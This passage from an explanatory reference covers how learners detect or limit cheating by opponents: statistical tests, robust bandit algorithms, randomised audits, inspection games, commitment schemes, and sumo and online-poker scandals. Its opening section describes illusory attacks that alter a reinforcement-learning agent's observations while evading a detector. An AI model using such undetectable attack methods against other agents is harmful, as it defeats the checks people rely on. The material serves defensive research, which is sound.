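| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Secrecy weakens the opponent's attack very little in CartPole but a lot in Hopper, where the perfect attack leaves the learner with 71% of its normal reward. The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the perfect attack was allowed to change the observations more.

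The trained attacks don't have a divergence of exactly zero, and the detector judged each episode separately, so a learner who combined episodes might do better. In HalfCheetah, for example, the detector flags 3% of honest episodes but never flagged the trained attack. Fewer than 5% of honest records would go 96 episodes without an alarm, so a run that long is some evidence of an attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of two of the tasks to ten people. The participants called 34% of the honest clips suspicious, 32% of the clips with illusory attacks, and more than 80% of the clips with earlier attack methods. With only about a hundred judgements of each kind of clip, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between honest and illusory clips.

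The agents were small networks trained for a million steps, so the rewards and detection rates describe systems of that time, not current ones. The perfect attack doesn't depend on how capable the learner is, because it removes the evidence. *CIVA* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that act on images, still uses the illusory attack as its example of an attack designed to avoid detection. CIVA's version only keeps each image close to a predicted one, a weaker requirement than matching the distribution of whole episodes.

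Small distortions can also add up. *On the Impact of Gaslighting on Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) studies an opponent who manipulates a decision-maker's observations. To stay undetected, the opponent must keep the expected shift in the decision-maker's beliefs below a limit at every stage. The paper's bound on the total distortion gains a new term at each stage and carries the earlier ones forward, often enlarged, so a limit on each stage doesn't ensure that the final beliefs are close to the truth. The work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the decision-maker judges each stage separately. Someone diverting nuclear material exploits the same weakness by spreading a theft over many periods.

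### Lying to a learner about preferences

An opponent can also supply false evidence through its choices. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who protects several targets and an attacker who picks one of them. The defender announces how often it will protect each target. It doesn't know what the targets are worth to the attacker, so it tries different levels of protection and learns from the attacker's responses.

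In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the attacker responds truthfully, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker. The usual convention breaks ties in the defender's favor, so the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 1/4 on average.

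Suppose the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A and earns 3/2, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. If the attacker always behaves this way, no amount of data will reveal the deception, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 would make the same choices.

The defender has ended up with its *maximin strategy*, the one with the best guaranteed result against any attacker. It could have worked this strategy out without any learning. Gan and colleagues prove that in these games the attacker can always do as well as possible by steering the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender can guarantee its maximin payoff, so it will never accept less from what it learns. This puts a lower limit on how heavily it guards the target that the attacker finally attacks. By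 pretending that the game is zero-sum, the attacker can reduce the protection of every useful target to this limit and then attack its favourite.

The model assumes that the learning phase is short enough to ignore and that the attacker never stops faking its preferences. An attacker who later acted on its true preferences might earn more for a while, but would reveal the deception.

### Committing to a policy

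To remedy this, the defender commits in advance to a *policy* that assigns a level of protection to every set of preferences it might learn. In the example, suppose the attacker can only be the real type or the type it imitates. If the defender learns that A is worth 3, it guards A 75% of the time, as before. If it learns that A is worth 1, it guards A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must then attack B to keep up the act, and gets 0.51. It would get 0.75 by telling the truth, so it no longer gains by lying.

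Gan and colleagues measure a policy by its *efficiency*. After shifting the payoffs so that none is negative, they divide the defender's payoff against an attacker who lies as well as possible by the payoff against the same attacker telling the truth, and take the lowest ratio over all attacker types. With 1 added to every payoff, a defender who ignores manipulation has an efficiency of 0.50/0.75, or 67%. The policy above raises this to 98%. It falls short of 100% only because the defender does slightly worse against an attacker who really values both targets equally.

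Their algorithm efficiently finds the best policy for any finite list of attacker types, and no type gains by lying under that policy. They also suggest a simpler policy for defenders who can't list the types. It leaves some uncertainty about which of several equally good targets the attacker will have to attack.

In randomly generated games, the defender's gain from accounting for manipulation depended on which types the attacker could imitate. With purely random types, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When Gan and colleagues added the zero-sum type to the list, the best policy did far better than ignoring manipulation, and sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have earned against a truthful attacker. The simpler policy usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy.

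### What undetected corruption costs

A learner who can't detect false reports can still limit the damage. Computer scientists study this in the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1. Its *regret* is the reward it misses by not always choosing the best arm. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an opponent who can alter the rewards before the learner sees them. The paper defines the total corruption C as the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

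Some regret of order C is unavoidable, because the opponent can make two worlds look the same. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm B always gives 1 in one world and always 0 in the other. In both worlds, the opponent reports 1/2 whenever the learner chooses B. This changes the reward by 1/2 per round, so a budget of C lasts for 2C rounds.

During those rounds the learner sees the same thing in both worlds, so it chooses B equally often in both. Each choice of A loses 1/2 in the first world, and each choice of B loses 1/2 in the second. The two regrets therefore add up to 2C × 1/2 = C, so at least one is C/2 or more. With C = 100, the learner loses at least 50 in one of the worlds, even if it knows the opponent's exact budget.

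This calculation counts the true rewards. If the learner receives the altered ones instead, hiding the difference between the arms completely does it no harm, because both arms then give the same reward. The opponent does more harm by leaving a small difference that is hard to notice. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses two such worlds to prove that regret is at least (1/16)√(C/Δ) in sufficiently long games, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and another. The paper's regret bound grows with √C instead of C, so receiving the reported rewards limits the damage here too.

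### Algorithms that tolerate false reports

Standard bandit algorithms can lose far more than C. A typical one tries each arm in turn and permanently drops any arm that looks clearly worse than another. The number of trials before it drops an arm grows only with ln T, so an opponent can get the best arm dropped by altering a few early rewards. The learner then loses something in every remaining round.

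Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this procedure in parallel. In each round, the learner picks one copy at random, choosing some far less often than others. A copy used in one round in 100 receives only about a hundredth of the corruption, because the opponent has to alter the rewards before it knows which copy will use them. The rarely used copies learn slowly but reliably, and when one of them drops an arm, the faster copies drop it too. The learner doesn't need C as an input. Its regret grows linearly with C, which is multiplied by K, the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, and some logarithmic factors.

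Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove the factor involving the gaps. Their algorithm works in stages, each roughly four times as long as the one before. It chooses an arm less often if that arm looked worse in the previous stage, but never stops trying it altogether. If the opponent uses 100 units of corruption in a stage of 10,000 rounds, it can shift an arm's estimated reward by at most about 0.02. Each stage uses only the estimates from the stage before, so early corruption soon loses its effect.

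Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of this algorithm is of order KC plus the usual regret without corruption. With ten arms (K) and a million rounds (T), the usual regret in the hardest case is of order √(KT), or about 3,200. KC reaches the same size once the opponent has introduced about 316 units of corruption (C).

### When the opponent sees the learner's choice first

Random choices protect the learner only if the opponent has to alter the rewards before seeing which arm the learner picks. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) study the bandit version of the cup game, where the opponent sees the chosen arm and its reward before deciding what to report.

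Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 1/2, and the opponent hides the good arm by reporting 1/2 for it. An opponent who can't see the learner's choice has to lower that arm's reward by 1/2 in every round, so a budget of 100 lasts 200 rounds. A learner who chooses evenly among the arms loses about 90 over those rounds. An opponent who sees the choice only has to change the reward when the learner picks the good arm, about one round in ten. The same budget then lasts about 2,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 900. Wang and colleagues prove that, with K arms and a budget of C, regret of order KC is unavoidable against an opponent who sees the choice.

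If the learner knows C, it can reach this limit by waiting longer to drop arms. After N trials of an arm, false reports can shift its average by at most C/N, so the learner adds C/N to its margin of error before comparing arms.

If the learner doesn't know C, performing well when rewards are reported honestly can make it easier to deceive, because the opponent has to alter fewer rewards. Take a million rounds in which arm A gives a reward of 1/2 and arm B gives 1, and suppose the opponent reports 0 whenever the learner picks B. The learner sees exactly what it would see in an honest world where B gives 0. Suppose its regret in that honest world would be at most 1,000, which is √T. Each choice of B adds 1/2 to its regret there, so it picks B at most 2,000 times on average. The opponent therefore needs to alter only about 2,000 rewards to make the learner lose 1/2 in each of the other 998,000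 rounds, or 499,000 in total.

The table below gives the best regret bounds that Wang and colleagues report, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. R is the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, which is the usual regret without corruption.

| When the opponent alters the reward | C known | C unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the choice | R + C | R + C |
| After seeing the choice | R + KC | √(KT) + KC² |

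The C² in the last entry is the best possible for an algorithm whose regret without corruption is of order √T. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a simple way to get such a bound, by assuming that C is √T. If the real C is smaller, the regret is of order √T. If it is larger, C² exceeds the number of rounds, which is the most the learner can lose.

Two 2026 papers find the same pattern in *linear bandits*, where an arm's reward depends on d known features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* achieves regret of order d√T + dC against an opponent who sees the learner's choice before acting, if the learner knows C. The dC term matches the lower bound up to logarithms. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* explains why a learner who doesn't know C can't in general do as well.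 If such a learner has regret of order d√T without corruption, then corruption of order √T, ignoring logarithms, is enough to make it lose a fixed amount per round for the whole game.

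## Audits, random stakes and commitments that make cheating detectable

A learner who can change how the game is run has better options than one who can only study the record. The simplest change is to add *audits*, independent checks that establish what happened in a round. Suppose the learner audits each round with probability a, and an audit flags every forced round and no honest ones.

An audited forced round is proof of cheating, like a second ace of spades on the table. A round is both forced and audited with probability aε, so by the same calculation as before, a 95% chance of detection takes

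n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − aε) ≈ 3/(aε) rounds.

If a learner audits a random share a of rounds and the opponent cheats in a share ε of rounds, the learner has about a 95% chance of auditing at least one cheated round within 3/(aε) rounds. That takes about 3/ε audits. With a = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 rounds and 30 audits. Auditing twice as often halves the number of rounds needed but leaves the number of audits the same.

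Detecting the cheating by counting losses takes 1,080 rounds at this cheating rate, and the advantage of audits grows as cheating becomes rarer. At ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 6,000 rounds with audits and 108,000 without. Audits also catch cheating that no test of the record can detect, such as forced wins that balance forced losses, or an invented record that exactly follows the distribution of honest play.

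Cheating less often doesn't change how many rounds the opponent can expect to force by the time an audit catches one, because every forced round carries the same risk a. The average is 1/a rounds, including the one caught. At a = 0.05 that is 20 rounds, however long they take. A forced loss gains the opponent one stake on average compared with honest play. If the learner cancels any round caught in an audit, the opponent profits from an average of 19 rounds before the first fine, so a fine of more than 19 stakes makes cheating unprofitable.

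### When the audit makes mistakes

Real audits can miss a forced round or flag an honest one, and the second kind of error does far more damage. The table shows how many audits the learner needs to hold the final false alarms and misses to 5% each:

| Cheating rate | Perfect audits | Audits that miss 10% of forced rounds | Audits that also flag 5% of honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 32 | about 120 |
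| 0.05 | 59 | 66 | about 390 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 332 | about 7,700 |

Misses only make the audits slightly less productive. But once honest rounds can raise a flag, a single flag no longer proves anything, and the learner has to count them. If an audit flags honest rounds with probability f and misses forced rounds with probability m, cheating raises the flag rate from f to f + ε(1 − m − f). When ε is much smaller than f, the number of audits is roughly

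10.8 · f(1 − f) / (ε²(1 − m − f)²),

which brings back the 1/ε² rate. With a = 0.05, the 7,700 audits in the last row would take 154,000 rounds, so in matching pennies the learner would do better to count losses.

Following up each alarm with a detailed investigation can restore the faster rate. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that such an investigation can always settle whether the alarm was justified. In that case the learner at ε = 0.01 needs only the 332 audits in the third column, plus detailed investigations of the roughly 19 rounds they flag. The initial audit can then have a fairly high false-alarm rate, provided the detailed investigation doesn't.

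### Why audits must be unpredictable

If the learner audits every twentieth round, the opponent can play honestly in those rounds and cheat in the others. Rothenstein and Zamir analyse this problem for a plant operator who may start polluting at any time between 0 and 1. An inspector can visit once, and a perfect inspection at time 1 ends the game. The damage is proportional to how long the pollution goes undiscovered.

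If the operator knows that the visit will come at time s, he can start at time 0 and pollute for time s, or start just after the visit and pollute for time 1 − s. The best predictable visit is therefore at time 1/2, and the damage is 1/2. If the visit is error-free, the inspector should instead choose its time at random, with density 1/(1 − s) between 0 and 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), which lowers the average damage to 1/e (about 0.37) whatever the operator does.

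With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the formula gives an average damage of 0.41. False alarms help the operator here because they reveal that the inspector has used up the visit, which the operator otherwise wouldn't notice. The operator can then start polluting at once.

After each round of a game, the learner can privately toss a coin to decide whether to audit it. The opponent then can't predict which rounds will be audited, but may still be able to tamper with the evidence. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a violator may alter the collection from which the inspector draws samples. His examples of what an inspector might sample were weapons on an assembly line and seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

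### Spending a few audits over several periods

Auditing at a constant rate suits a long game. A learner with only a few audits also has to decide when to use them. In Dresher's game, the learner has fewer audits than periods, and the opponent wants to cheat once and can see each audit as it happens. Suppose the opponent wins 1 from the learner by cheating successfully and loses 1 to the learner if caught.

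With two periods and one audit, the first period gives the opponent these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays honestly | Opponent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Learner audits | 1 | −1 |
| Learner waits | 0 | 1 |

The top-left entry is 1 because the learner has no audit left, so the opponent can cheat safely in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the learner will certainly audit the second period, so the opponent stays honest.

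If the learner audits the first period with probability p, an opponent who waits earns p on average, and one who cheats at once earns 1 − 2p. The learner does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3. The opponent then earns 1/3 on average either way.

The solution for three periods builds on this one. If both players let the first period pass, they are in the two-period game, which is worth 1/3 to the opponent. The opponent now earns p + (1 − p)/3 by waiting and still earns 1 − 2p by cheating at once. Setting these equal gives p = 1/4 and an expected gain of 1/2 for the opponent. Overall, the learner uses the audit in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2.

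The opponent gains from seeing the audits. If the learner could keep the audit secret until the end, it would choose each of the three periods with probability 1/3, and the opponent's expected gain would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Opponents who cheat several times

An opponent in a long game will usually want to cheat more than once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves Dresher's game for any number of planned violations, each with its own reward. For example, the last in a series of thefts of nuclear material may be worth the most because it completes a bomb. The game ends when the learner catches a violation, and the penalty is b times the reward that violation would have brought.

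For n remaining periods and m remaining audits, define

s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) · b^(m − i), with i running from 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The learner should audit the next period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

With n = 3, m = 1 and b = 1, this is 1/4, as before. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty (b = 0), the formula reduces to m/n, and every choice of m periods is equally likely.

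The formula doesn't depend on how many more violations the opponent plans or on the rewards for them. The learner can therefore calculate the right audit probability even though skipping an audit usually means not learning whether the opponent cheated in that period. In the three-period game, an opponent who hopes to cheat twice, with a reward of 1 each time, expects to gain 3/4 instead of 1/2, but the learner still audits the first period with probability 1/4.

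Von Stengel proves that this property holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward, so it fails when every offence carries the same fine but the rewards differ. The model also assumes that audits never err.

### Announcing the audit policy

So far the learner has gained whatever a caught opponent loses. In practice, a learner may prefer honest play to catching a cheater, because a discovered violation means deterrence has failed. Suppose that when a violation is caught, the opponent loses 1 and the learner loses 1/2. In the first period of the two-period game, the learner still audits with probability 1/3, but the opponent now cheats with probability 2/3. The learner loses 2/3 on average over the whole game.

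If the learner instead announces the 1/3 in advance and is bound by it, the opponent plays honestly in the first period, although cheating would earn the same 1/3. The inspector's announced test had the same effect in the accounting game. The learner's average loss halves to 1/3, and the opponent's expected gain doesn't change.

Von Stengel, building on Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s, shows that this holds for any number of periods and violations. The opponent plays honestly while audits remain and cheats as often as planned once they run out.

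The learner must be bound by the audit probability it announces. Otherwise, a learner who expects honest play would rather save the audit for later, and an opponent who knows this would cheat. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another randomising device whose probabilities the opponent can verify. The learner publishes the probability of an audit but keeps each result secret until the opponent has acted.

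### Choosing the rounds that reveal most

A learner without audits may still be able to choose moves or stakes that make cheating easier to detect. Herman Chernoff founded the theory of such choices in 1959. In his survey *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), he describes an experimenter who decides after each result whether to continue and, if so, which experiment to run next. Later researchers call this controlled sensing or active sequential hypothesis testing, according to *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (2019).

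Suppose the opponent forces 20% of rounds at a stake of 10 but only 2% at a stake of 1, always against the learner. The evidence per round grows with the square of the cheating rate, so one large round provides about a hundred times as much evidence as a small one. A one-sided Wald test needs about 150 large rounds or 15,000 small ones to detect the cheating, and the learner loses about 300 units either way.

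The two costs match because the opponent's cheating rate is proportional to the stake, as in the plan that was hardest to detect in the accounting game. If the rate rises more steeply than that, large rounds cost less and also give a faster answer. If it rises less steeply, large rounds are still faster but cost more.

Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012) prove in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* that, with two fully specified hypotheses and a fixed number of rounds, always using the single most informative action makes the error probability fall at the fastest possible rate. Choosing actions at random or based on earlier results can't improve on this rate.

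Earlier results become useful when there are three or more hypotheses. Suppose the opponent may have marked a red pack of cards, a blue pack or neither. With the marked pack the opponent forces 20% of rounds, and the learner chooses the pack for each round. Chernoff's approach is to take the hypothesis that currently fits best and choose the action that best separates it from its closest rival:

- If the red pack looks marked, the learner plays with the red pack. Each round then provides about 0.02 nats against both other hypotheses, so an accusation takes about 150 rounds once the learner has settled on that pack.
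- If neither pack looks marked, the learner divides the rounds between them. This provides about 0.01 nats per round against each rival, so clearing the opponent takes about 300 rounds.

A learner who kept alternating regardless of the results would need about 300 rounds for the accusation too.

*The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) credits Chernoff with proving that his procedure is asymptotically optimal for finitely many hypotheses, and extends the result to infinitely many. The infinite case applies when the cheating rate could take any value. Chernoff's proof required every action to separate every pair of hypotheses. The card example breaks this condition, because playing with the red pack gives no evidence about whether the blue one is marked. Nitinawarat and colleagues modify the procedure so that it no longer needs the condition.

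These results assume that each action produces outcomes from a fixed distribution under each hypothesis. According to Chernoff's survey, most of the literature also treats the result of a chosen experiment as independent of earlier results. But an opponent who realises that the learner is probing can stop cheating in the informative rounds. The learner should therefore make test rounds look like ordinary ones.

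### Stakes revealed after the moves

The opponent who returned small wins and took large ones had to know the stake before deciding whether to force a round. If the players draw the stake after the result is fixed, the learner's win rate w is the same at every stake, and the opponent's average profit per round becomes

average stake × (1 − 2w).

This is positive only if w is below 1/2. The opponent can still return wins, but each one now gives back as much on average as a forced loss takes, so the opponent can't fully compensate for the forced losses and still profit. A learner who records only wins and losses can therefore detect any steady, profitable scheme.

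When stakes of 1 and 10 are equally likely, the average stake is 5.5. To earn 0.45 per round, as in the earlier example, the opponent has to make the learner's loss rate exceed its win rate by about 8.2 percentage points. This lowers the learner's win rate to 45.9%, which takes about 1,600 rounds to detect. When the opponent knew the stakes in advance, the hardest plan to detect earned the same amount and took about 2,700 rounds to detect.

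Late stakes work only if the opponent can't change the result after learning the stake and can't predict or control the draw. The players can use cryptography to ensure both conditions.

### Commitment schemes

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. If one person tossed a coin and reported the result, the other would have no reason to believe it. Blum's solution is a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a locked box. The sender can't change the contents, and the receiver can't read them until the sender provides the key.

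Blum's protocol relies on large numbers being hard to factor, but small numbers show the idea. Alice picks two primes, 3 and 7, and tells Bob only their product, 21. Bob secretly picks 2, squares it, and sends Alice the remainder after dividing by 21, which is 4. Four numbers below 21 have squares that leave this remainder, and they form two pairs that each add up to 21: 2 and 19, and 5 and 16. Alice can find all four because she knows the primes, but she can't tell which pair contains Bob's number. She guesses a pair, and Bob then reveals his 2.

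Alice has a 1/2 chance of being right. Bob can't switch to the other pair after hearing a correct guess, because with large primes finding that pair is as hard as factoring the product. (Bob also needs proof that Alice's number has the right form.)

A simpler modern method uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The sender writes "heads" or "tails", adds a long random string, and sends the fingerprint of the whole text. Later the sender reveals the text, and the receiver checks that it matches the fingerprint. Without the random string, the receiver could compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one the sender chose.

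In matching pennies, the learner sends a commitment to heads or tails, the opponent announces its choice, and the learner then reveals its own. The commitment hides the learner's choice until the reveal and prevents the learner from changing it. Both players can work out the winner themselves, so neither has to trust the other's report.

Commitments can also protect random draws. To audit one round in twenty, each player commits to a number from 1 to 20 before the round, and both reveal their numbers afterwards. If the sum is a multiple of 20, the learner audits the round. As long as one player chose at random, the chance of an audit is 1/20, whatever the other chose. The players can draw a late stake the same way.

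The same tool makes tampering harder. The opponent commits to a full log of each round before anyone knows which rounds the learner will audit, so it can't falsify only the logs that the learner will examine.

### What commitments do not prevent

A player who is about to lose can refuse to open a commitment and blame a bad connection. If the players replay abandoned rounds, an opponent who abandons 10% of its losing rounds wins 0.50/0.95, or 52.6%, of the rounds that count. The players should therefore treat a refusal as a loss. In the version of matching pennies above, only the learner has a commitment to open, so the opponent cannot cheat this way.

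A commitment also protects only the message. It doesn't help if the opponent has a camera behind the learner or software on the learner's computer, or if the learner's choices are easy to guess. In a game of skill, it doesn't stop the opponent from getting moves from a helper.

A commitment doesn't make a report true either. If the opponent commits to a false account of something only the opponent observed, the commitment proves only that the account hasn't changed since. The learner still needs an audit, or some other trusted record, to check the account against.

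### What detection is worth in Kuhn poker

Metzner and Zwillinger put numbers on the value of cheating and detection in the three-card poker game from the beginning of this reference, where a cheat looks at the face-down card. The payoffs below assume that both players know how often the other peeks and adjust their play:

| Who peeks in every hand | Average payoff to player 1, in dollars per hand |
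|---|---|
| Nobody | −1/18 |
| Player 1 only | 1/9 |
| Player 2 only | −1/9 |
| Both | 0 |

Being the only player who peeks is worth 1/6 of a dollar per hand to player 1 but only 1/18 to player 2. When both players peek often enough, the payoff stays at zero over a range of peeking rates. If both peek 90% of the time, for example, a small change in either player's rate does not affect the payoff.

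Player 1 would need a long record to notice player 2's peeking from winnings alone. Every hand ends with a gain or loss of one or two dollars, so the standard deviation is between about 1 and 2. Detecting a drop of 1/18 per hand with 5% false positive and false negative rates takes between about 3,500 and 14,000 hands. The cards and bets would reveal the peeking sooner, since a peeking player never calls a bet with the losing card. A perfect audit of a single hand would be enough, because player 2 peeks in every hand.

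Metzner and Zwillinger then let each player detect the other's peeking with some probability. The players finish the betting as usual, and a player who has caught the other wins the hand regardless of the cards. If each catches the other, both get their money back. When both players always peek, player 1 gains more from detection than player 2 does.

Metzner and Zwillinger attribute this to player 1's disadvantage from betting first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the game is already even when both players always peek and neither can detect the other's peeking. Metzner and Zwillinger also set the detection probabilities instead of deriving them from the play, so their results help a player decide how much to pay for an audit but not how to carry one out.

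## What the tests found in sumo, online poker and chess

In sumo, online poker and chess, investigators don't know in advance how likely each result is under honest play, because the results don't come from a private coin toss. They have to estimate these probabilities from play they believe to be honest, and an error in the estimate can look like cheating.

### Sumo wrestlers who need an eighth win

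In a rigged sumo bout the two wrestlers cheat together, and the learner is an outside observer. Each top wrestler fights 15 bouts per tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, and seven wins mean a fall. Duggan and Levitt (2002) calculated in *Winning Isn't Everything* that the eighth win is worth about 11 places and any other win about three. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses on the last day therefore has much more at stake than an opponent who already has eight wins. Both can profit if the opponent loses on purpose in return for money or a later win.

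Duggan and Levitt studied more than 32,000 sumo bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout was honest, 19.6% of them would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%, respectively.

Wrestlers differ in skill, so Duggan and Levitt also compared each wrestler's results with his results in other bouts against the same opponent. On the last day, a wrestler who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than this baseline, a gap of about 12 standard errors. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear excess on day 11. If thrown bouts explain the whole excess, opponents threw about half of these last-day bouts, because throwing a bout raises the other wrestler's chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

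At that rate, about 40 bouts are enough to detect the rigging with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. But an average wrestler reaches the last day with seven wins in only about one tournament in five, and there are six tournaments a year, so collecting 40 such bouts from one wrestler would take more than 30 years. Duggan and Levitt had enough data because they pooled bouts from 281 wrestlers, so their main result can't identify who took part.

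### Extra effort or a thrown bout

Duggan and Levitt tested whether wrestlers who needed a win were simply trying harder by looking at the next time the same two wrestlers met. If a wrestler had won the bout he needed, his win rate in that next meeting was about 10 percentage points lower than in the surrounding meetings. His results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost the bout they needed showed no such dip.

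A returned favour, unlike extra effort, explains why only the winners of one bout do worse in the next. Trading wins this way leaves both wrestlers better off. Duggan and Levitt estimate that the returned wins offset about two-thirds of the excess wins. They suspect that cash covered the rest but have no evidence of it.

Their other tests vary in strength:

- The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting on match-fixing. This fits rigging better than effort, but three tournaments are a small sample.
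- The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in the running for a prize. This is weaker evidence, because such an opponent has a reason to try harder too.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the allegedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. In bouts involving a wrestler named as clean, there was no significant excess.

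Hori and Iwamoto (2013), in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, also examine lower-division wrestlers, who fight seven bouts per tournament and for whom the fourth win matters most. If effort alone produced the excess, it should appear among these wrestlers too, but Hori and Iwamoto found none. They point out that these wrestlers have little money to buy wins and little chance to return one, because they are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament.

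The reversal also appears over a longer period, 1983 to 2019, in an analysis that Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024) added to the August 2026 version of *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*. Winners of critical bouts did 6.8 points worse at the next meeting than at the two meetings before the critical bout, while losers showed no clear change.

Kashaev and colleagues then ran a test that makes fewer assumptions about how other factors affect the chance of winning. They took 344 pairs of wrestlers in which each had at some point needed a win against the other, and labelled one wrestler in each pair A. If earlier bouts had no influence, A's chance of winning the next meeting would not depend on which wrestler had needed to win the earlier one. A won 47.0% of the meetings that followed a bout A had needed to win, and 55.7% of those that followed a bout the opponent had needed to win. A gap this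 large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

### The text messages of 2011

Direct evidence came nine years after Duggan and Levitt's paper, when police in an unrelated inquiry into illegal betting found text messages on wrestlers' phones that suggested they had sold bouts (The Independent, *Thrown open*). Three wrestlers admitted taking part, according to The Diplomat (2011). The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its spring tournament and punished 23 wrestlers and elders, forcing most of them out.

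Hori and Iwamoto measured the excess before and after the scandal for salaried wrestlers below the title ranks. The table gives their results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Period | Excess wins on the last day | Winner's change at a meeting in the next tournament |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 – January 2000 | 27.2 (2.3) | −14.5 (2.2) |
| March 2000 – January 2011 | 10.9 (2.5) | −3.0 (2.6) |
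| May 2011 – July 2012 | 6.8 (7.4) | −3.1 (9.4) |

The middle row covers the years just before the scandal. In those years, the last-day excess is still clear but the reversal is not, so an investigator who looked only for returned wins would have missed rigging that the text messages later revealed. There would be no reversal if wrestlers paid for wins in cash instead of returning them.

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that after the scandal rigging fell to a level that statistics can't detect, though they note that the wrestlers may have learned to hide it better. Because the sample is so small, rigging could be quite common and still go undetected. The last row rules out a return to the rates of the 1990s, but it is compatible with anything from no rigging to as much as in the decade before the scandal.

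The punishments broadly matched the statistics. From 2000 to 2011, the excess in the last three days was about 20 points when both wrestlers were later punished, and 4.5 points when neither was. The 4.5-point excess is more than three standard errors above zero, so some unpunished wrestlers had probably rigged bouts too.

None of this shows whether a particular competitor cheated. The association expelled the wrestler Sokokurai, who denied involvement and went to court. The court found insufficient evidence against him, and the association accepted the ruling, The Japan Times (2013) reported. Its president apologised, according to Japan Today (2013).

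### Poker accounts that saw the hidden cards

In online poker, the company that runs the site deals the cards and keeps the full record of each hand. Players see only their own cards and those shown at the end of a hand. A cheat with access to the company's software can see everyone's cards, and the other players have to detect the cheating from an incomplete record.

A player who had lost $70,000 to an account called NioNio on the poker site UltimateBet examined hand histories (logs of individual hands) with another player. They found that NioNio rarely lost, and later identified seven more suspicious accounts, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Poker Pros Helped Solve Online Betting Scandals*.

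An Australian player compared NioNio's winnings with those of accounts that had played a similar number of hands. Those accounts' results reflect the luck and skill of real players, so the comparison doesn't require a theory of perfect poker. Consumerist quotes the resulting claim that NioNio's record was less likely than winning a one-in-a-million lottery on four consecutive days. That probability is below 1 in 10²⁴, which corresponds to about ten standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution.

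Nobody can verify a probability that small from data, because it depends on the exact shape of the distribution far beyond any observed result. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were too small by a factor of a trillion. Even then, if a million honest accounts each had that chance of such a record, the probability that at least one of them produced it would be only about one in a million.

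The number of hands needed to detect a poker cheat from winnings alone depends mostly on how restrained the cheat is. Suppose the result of a hand has a standard deviation of ten big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet), and an excellent honest player wins 0.1 big blinds per hand on average. An investigator who allows 5% false alarms and 5% misses needs about 6,800 hands to tell this player from a cheat who averages 0.5, and about 430,000 hands if the cheat averages only 0.15.

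UltimateBet's owner, Tokwiro, confirmed that unauthorised code had let cheats see other players' cards, Card Player reported. Tokwiro said the cheating ran from March 2006 to December 2007, while Consumerist gives January 2005 to January 2008. The regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, fined Tokwiro $1.5 million and ordered it to repay more than $22 million to players, according to Card Player's account of the final report.

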